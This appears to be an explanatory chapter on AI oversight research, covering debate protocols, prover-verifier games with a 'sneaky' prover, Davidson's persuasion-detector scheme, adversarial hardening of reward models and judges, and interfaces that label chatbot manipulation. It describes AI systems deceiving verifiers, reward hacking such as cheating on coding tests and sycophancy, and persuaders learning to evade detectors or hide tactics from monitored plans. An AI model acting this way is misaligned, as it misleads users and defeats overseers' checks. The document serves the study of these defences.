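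Stability means that if each subclaim's probability is wrong by at most ε, the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. Overturning the majority would require a quarter of those favorable studies to be wrong, so ρ is 4. They think much scientific and legal reasoning is similarly robust because it combines many pieces of evidence.

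A long chain of reasoning, where Z counts as true only if all its statements are true, is a very poor candidate for this protocol. If a conclusion requires 1,000 true statements and exactly one, chosen at random, is always false, each statement has only a 0.1% probability of being wrong, but the conclusion is wrong every time. That makes ρ equal to 1,000. Repeatedly splitting the statements in half lowers ρ to 2 in each round, but this takes ten rounds and reduces the guaranteed reward to 1/2,048. For mathematics, where a single bad step also invalidates the argument, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker instead.

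The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. This is safer than accepting incorrect arguments, but Alice may be unable to find a stable argument for some true conclusions. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error caused by the definition of stability. Three of the researchers later found and fixed it.

The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure for constructing him requires the correct answers, which would take an impossible amount of computing to find. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a Bob who is good enough. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first end-to-end test with trained language models, using long-text reasoning tasks with verifiable answers. They describe it as a study of "incentive misalignment."

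Finally, the theorem assumes that the person's verdict in the last round is correct, just as Christiano treated the human prior as an oracle. The person judges only one small claim, which should leave much less room for persuasion than a whole argument would. But the last round carries the largest reward, so a debater who can word that claim misleadingly has the most to gain by doing so there.

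## Training judges against deliberate deceivers

In debate, an opponent points out mistakes that a judge might miss. Developers can also try to harden the judge by training a model to fool it on questions with known answers, correcting the judge's mistakes, and repeating the process. This is useful only if the judge also gets better at catching a new deceiver trained from scratch against the improved judge. Otherwise, the judge may have learned only to recognize the earlier deceivers' tactics.

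### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each solution reached the right answer. The verifier in the main run had been trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover.

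The prompt assigned the prover one of two roles, helpful or sneaky. In both roles, the prover earned reward for solutions that convinced the verifier, but they had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

The idea comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly. A neural network isn't guaranteed to do that, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for approximate versions of two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects wrong solutions, even from a prover trying to fool it.

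Training went in rounds.

1. Train a new verifier on solutions from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones.
2. Train a new prover in both roles against this verifier, typically until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.
3. Add the new solutions to the collection and start again.

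Only the collection of solutions carries over from one round to the next. The prover and verifier train on separate halves of the problems.

A recognizable style in the sneaky prover's solutions could have spoiled the experiment, because the verifier could then reject them without checking any math. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened with one version of the reward, which put being right (or wrong, for the sneaky prover) ahead of being convincing. Their preferred version gave a flat penalty to any solution that the verifier scored below average, whatever its answer. At the end of the first round, a very small model could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly, but by the last round it did little better than chance.

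### Who became harder to fool

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to attack them, using three rewards. The attacks took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attack beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three attacks kept working against the smaller verifier from the main run until the fifth and last round.

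So the improvement held against freshly trained deceivers, at least for that much training. Kirchner and colleagues say their attacks are far from a complete test. The improvement also depended on the relative size of the models. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because a sneaky prover of the same size can easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

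The wrong solutions became more subtle. An early one, about how many glasses of lemonade somebody had left, digressed into the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one concerned two roommates painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. It added up the rooms' areas correctly but gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the roommates bought four gallons instead of three and paid $100 each instead of $75. Not every late solution was this subtle, and one from the same round used 11 as the number of days in November.

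Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 paid contractors to judge solutions in 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper. With each round, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

The contractors were slower and less accurate when they judged solutions from a model that the researchers had rewarded only for correct answers, especially on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most. This model solved the most problems, but it began solving each one in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

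The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. People's accuracy on its solutions fell over the rounds, but this result comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The contractors judged the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain the decline. If the decline is real, a model trained only against a small verifier also learned to fool people. Training made the verifier harder to fool, but the contractors had no such training, so their accuracy may have fallen because the solutions became more deceptive.

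Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, as ordinary RLHF does. Repeated rounds still made the verifier somewhat more robust, but the same pilot found no significant improvement in people's accuracy. The successful version required knowing every correct answer during training. For questions that nobody can check, one would have to hope that a prover trained on questions people can check would still write checkable solutions.

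### The cost of being checkable

The helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained for correctness alone, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues called this gap a legibility tax and suggested avoiding it by having one model find the answer and another explain it.

Kim and Lee first trained a "solver" for correctness, then a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator, which knew the correct answer, wrote convincing arguments for wrong ones. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. In their version of the original game, a single model did both jobs and was right only 22.3% of the time. They caution that this model had no room to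 reason before writing its proof, which may account for part of the gap.

The translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was in 43% of the test problems. In those cases it writes reasons for a finished answer, like the plain explanations that misled judges in Cai and colleagues' study. Kim and Lee rely on the verifier to reject these reasons. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which is encouraging, but Kim and Lee did not run any tests with people.

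### A catalog of manipulation

A math verifier only has to notice that a solution is wrong, and it doesn't have to say how the solution misled anyone. In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson proposed a scheme that would produce such descriptions, so that people could learn from them. It has three parts:

- **A persuader** tries to convince people of statements that the experimenters know to be true or false.
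- **An analyst** studies the conversations and describes the persuader's techniques clearly enough for a person to check whether a given text uses them.
- **Detectors** learn to flag these techniques, and people check a random sample of the flags.

The persuader then trains against people who can see the flags, so it has to find techniques that the detectors don't yet flag. The analyst describes these techniques, the detectors learn to flag them, and the cycle repeats with each new generation of models. Developers would release the detectors but never the persuader. Davidson saw this as a complement to debate, where both sides might manipulate people.

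Some techniques, such as appeals to emotion, would be easy to recognize. Others would be hard to notice until someone pointed them out, such as using "important" in two slightly different senses so that the conclusion doesn't follow.

Detectors could also report how much more often deceptive models use a technique than truthful ones do in similar conversations. Suppose deceptive models use it three times as often, and one argument in ten supports a false conclusion. By the same calculation as in the coughing example, seeing the technique raises the chance that the conclusion is false from 10% to 25%. That would justify a closer look, but rejecting every flagged argument would discard three true conclusions for each false one.

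### Honest techniques and their imitations

Davidson argues that this contest would push honest persuaders toward asymmetric techniques, the ones that appear more often in support of true conclusions.

If the persuader sometimes uses an asymmetric technique when it is telling the truth, detectors will learn to recognize the technique, because it is good evidence of honesty. The persuader will then use it whenever it can, because it earns more trust. Even an honest persuader will stop using symmetric techniques once detectors treat them as warning signs, because it does better without them.

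A dishonest persuader will avoid them too, and will write something that only looks like an asymmetric technique. The outcome therefore depends on whether the persuader is better at imitating these techniques than the detectors are at spotting imitations.

The argument assumes the persuader cares only about its reward in the current conversation. A persuader with longer-term plans might avoid honest techniques even when telling the truth, so that detectors never learned to recognize honesty. Davidson doesn't expect ordinary training to produce this behavior, but sets aside the case of a misaligned model that deliberately gives up reward.

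Imitation can also make an asymmetric feature symmetric. Suppose, with invented numbers, that persuaders give exact page references in 80% of true arguments and 20% of false ones. A page reference then multiplies the odds that a conclusion is true by four. If liars learn to give page references 80% of the time, a reference is no longer evidence of truth, and the feature is symmetric by the frequency definition. It stays useful only if somebody looks up the page. Honest debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment had a similar advantage because software checked every quotation. Liars would learn what to copy from detectors that recognize only the appearance of good evidence.

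Davidson compares the scheme to imitative generalization. The catalog of techniques plays the role of Z, the arguments with known answers are the data, and new conversations are the questions whose answers nobody can check. Davidson thinks progress on either could help the other. Like Z, the catalog is written by a model and judged by people, so a plausible description of a harmless habit could get in. Testing each entry against arguments with known answers would help remove such entries.

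### Who gets to read the catalog

One reader of the proposal objected that a list of techniques that reliably deceive people would be useful to criminals, autocrats and advertisers. Teaching the public to resist the techniques would mean revealing them, and they would remain dangerous until nearly everyone had learned the defense. Other AI systems could also learn them from the published results. The reader compared the project to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and suggested that it might be best to record how hard the results were to obtain and then destroy them.

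The objection is strongest for techniques that are new, powerful and easy to use. The same reader thought these may be rare, because people have probably evolved to resist deception by others of roughly equal intelligence. If so, a very effective new technique might require superhuman ability to use, which would make it less useful to human criminals but not to advanced AI systems. Releasing detectors without the catalog would reduce the risk, but people would have to trust the detectors' flags without being able to check them.

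### Reward models that train against attacks

Developers can harden a reward model without telling the public anything. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to write responses that one reward model scored high and a second scored very low. They added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as examples of bad answers, trained a new reward model, and attacked that one too.

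The first attacks made three leading reward models prefer the worse response, which human judges confirmed for 79–100% of the sampled attacks. Many of these responses were odd text that no careful reader would like. After two rounds of hardening, newly trained attackers of the same kind no longer succeeded. Ordinary RLHF also optimizes new text against the reward model, and with the hardened model, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps. The process took three times as much computing as standard RLHF.

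Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that this method finds only errors on which the two reward models disagree. If both had learned from people to overrate confident prose, the attacker would get no reward for writing it. The method therefore mainly removes weaknesses peculiar to one reward model, and may leave the more serious ones that reward models learn from people.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training a scoring model against one attack protects it against others. Training against small edits did little to protect against inserted text, and training against inserted text often did little to protect against small edits. Combining four kinds of training gave the broadest protection. They then attacked each finished reward model from scratch, editing a worse response up to 512 times to try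 to make it outscore a better one.

| Type of edit | Attacks that succeeded, before and after hardening | Average number of edits, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and shuffled words | 93% → 63% | 98 → 276 |
| Word swaps guided by the model's internals | 95% → 65% | 94 → 272 |
| Natural-sounding word swaps | 99% → 97% | 49 → 83 |

The averages count a failed attack as 512 edits. Hardening slowed all three attacks, but it hardly reduced the success rate of natural-sounding swaps, which the training had not included. Tamber and colleagues warn that a judge can look more robust than it is if the attacker gives up early. Hardening brought a modest gain in RLHF. A language-model judge preferred models trained against the hardened reward models in about 46% of comparisons and those trained against ordinary ones in 39–43%, and the rest were ties.

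### An auditor that reads the judge

Davidson also considered detectors that use signs people can't understand, which might catch more deception but would be harder to check. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, built something similar. Their "auditor" reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. They trained it against a "hacker" that earned more for high-scoring responses that got past it. They then froze the auditor and trained a new model on the reward

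R × A^γ

where R is the original score and γ, usually 2, sets how strict the auditor is. Genuine high-scoring responses kept about 80% of their reward, and exploits kept 5–7%.

The table shows results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy column shows how often the model abandoned correct answers when users disagreed, and the last column shows how often it cheated on coding tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Cheating on coding tests |
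|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34% | 4% |
| Original reward model | 68% | 57% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43% | 32% |
| Original reward model with auditor | 36% | 18% |

Beigi and colleagues say the last two rows differ because a new model can eventually find its way around a retrained reward model, while the auditor keeps checking each response. But the auditor was frozen too, and the new model got more reward whenever it got past the auditor. The auditor resisted fresh optimization better than the retrained reward model did, but cheating on coding tests was still more than four times as common as before training. An auditor trained on sycophancy transferred well to overlong answers but poorly to coding.

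*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports a stronger result on math problems. In new reinforcement learning runs, an ordinary judge began accepting wrong answers wholesale in 5 of 10 runs on one set of problems and 3 of 10 on another, while a hardened judge did so in none. The paper leaves open whether repeated rounds of attack and hardening would help further.

### Warning people

Training people to resist persuasion is an older idea. In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to weak versions of an argument helps people resist stronger ones later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which applies the theory to AI, describes a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos about manipulation techniques. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) explores a more active approach, in which people role-play the training of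 a language model.

Even a short warning can help people resist AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or one of 15 other political questions with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read that language models can sound confident, may have motives other than accuracy, and may present only one side.

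The warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37–60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for added no significant protection. The warning didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI generally.

Warnings hardly helped the AI judges in Cai and colleagues' study, which measured whether judges could recognize wrong answers, whereas Orchinik and Rand measured only how much people changed their views. Their political questions mostly have reasonable arguments on both sides, so the experiments can't show whether warned people got better at rejecting bad arguments or just resisted good and bad arguments alike. The chatbots also weren't trained against warned people, so one that had learned to win back their trust might persuade them more.

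### Labeling manipulation as it happens

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface called DISARM that resembles Davidson's detectors. 488 people asked a chatbot for advice without knowing that it had instructions to steer them toward something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. About half used DISARM. After the third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply as applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic and described the hidden motive it might serve.

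People who used the interface moved 78% less toward the chatbot's goal than those who didn't. They also considered its advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical and reliable. But the interface told people that the chatbot was manipulative and what it might be after, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of recognizing tactics from the benefit of distrusting the chatbot altogether. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment also can't show how often such an interface would lead people to distrust honest advice.

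The labels were also unrealistically good, because the interface took them from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, naming the tactic it would use. Smith and colleagues had first tried to detect tactics from the conversation alone. Two of the researchers labeled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. This is a serious problem for Davidson's proposal, which needs descriptions clear enough for people to check and detectors that can apply them.

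The chatbot followed a fixed prompt and backed off when people resisted, so it never had to adapt to the labels. If developers trained a chatbot to persuade people who could see the labels, it would have an incentive to leave the tactic out of its plan and use it anyway.
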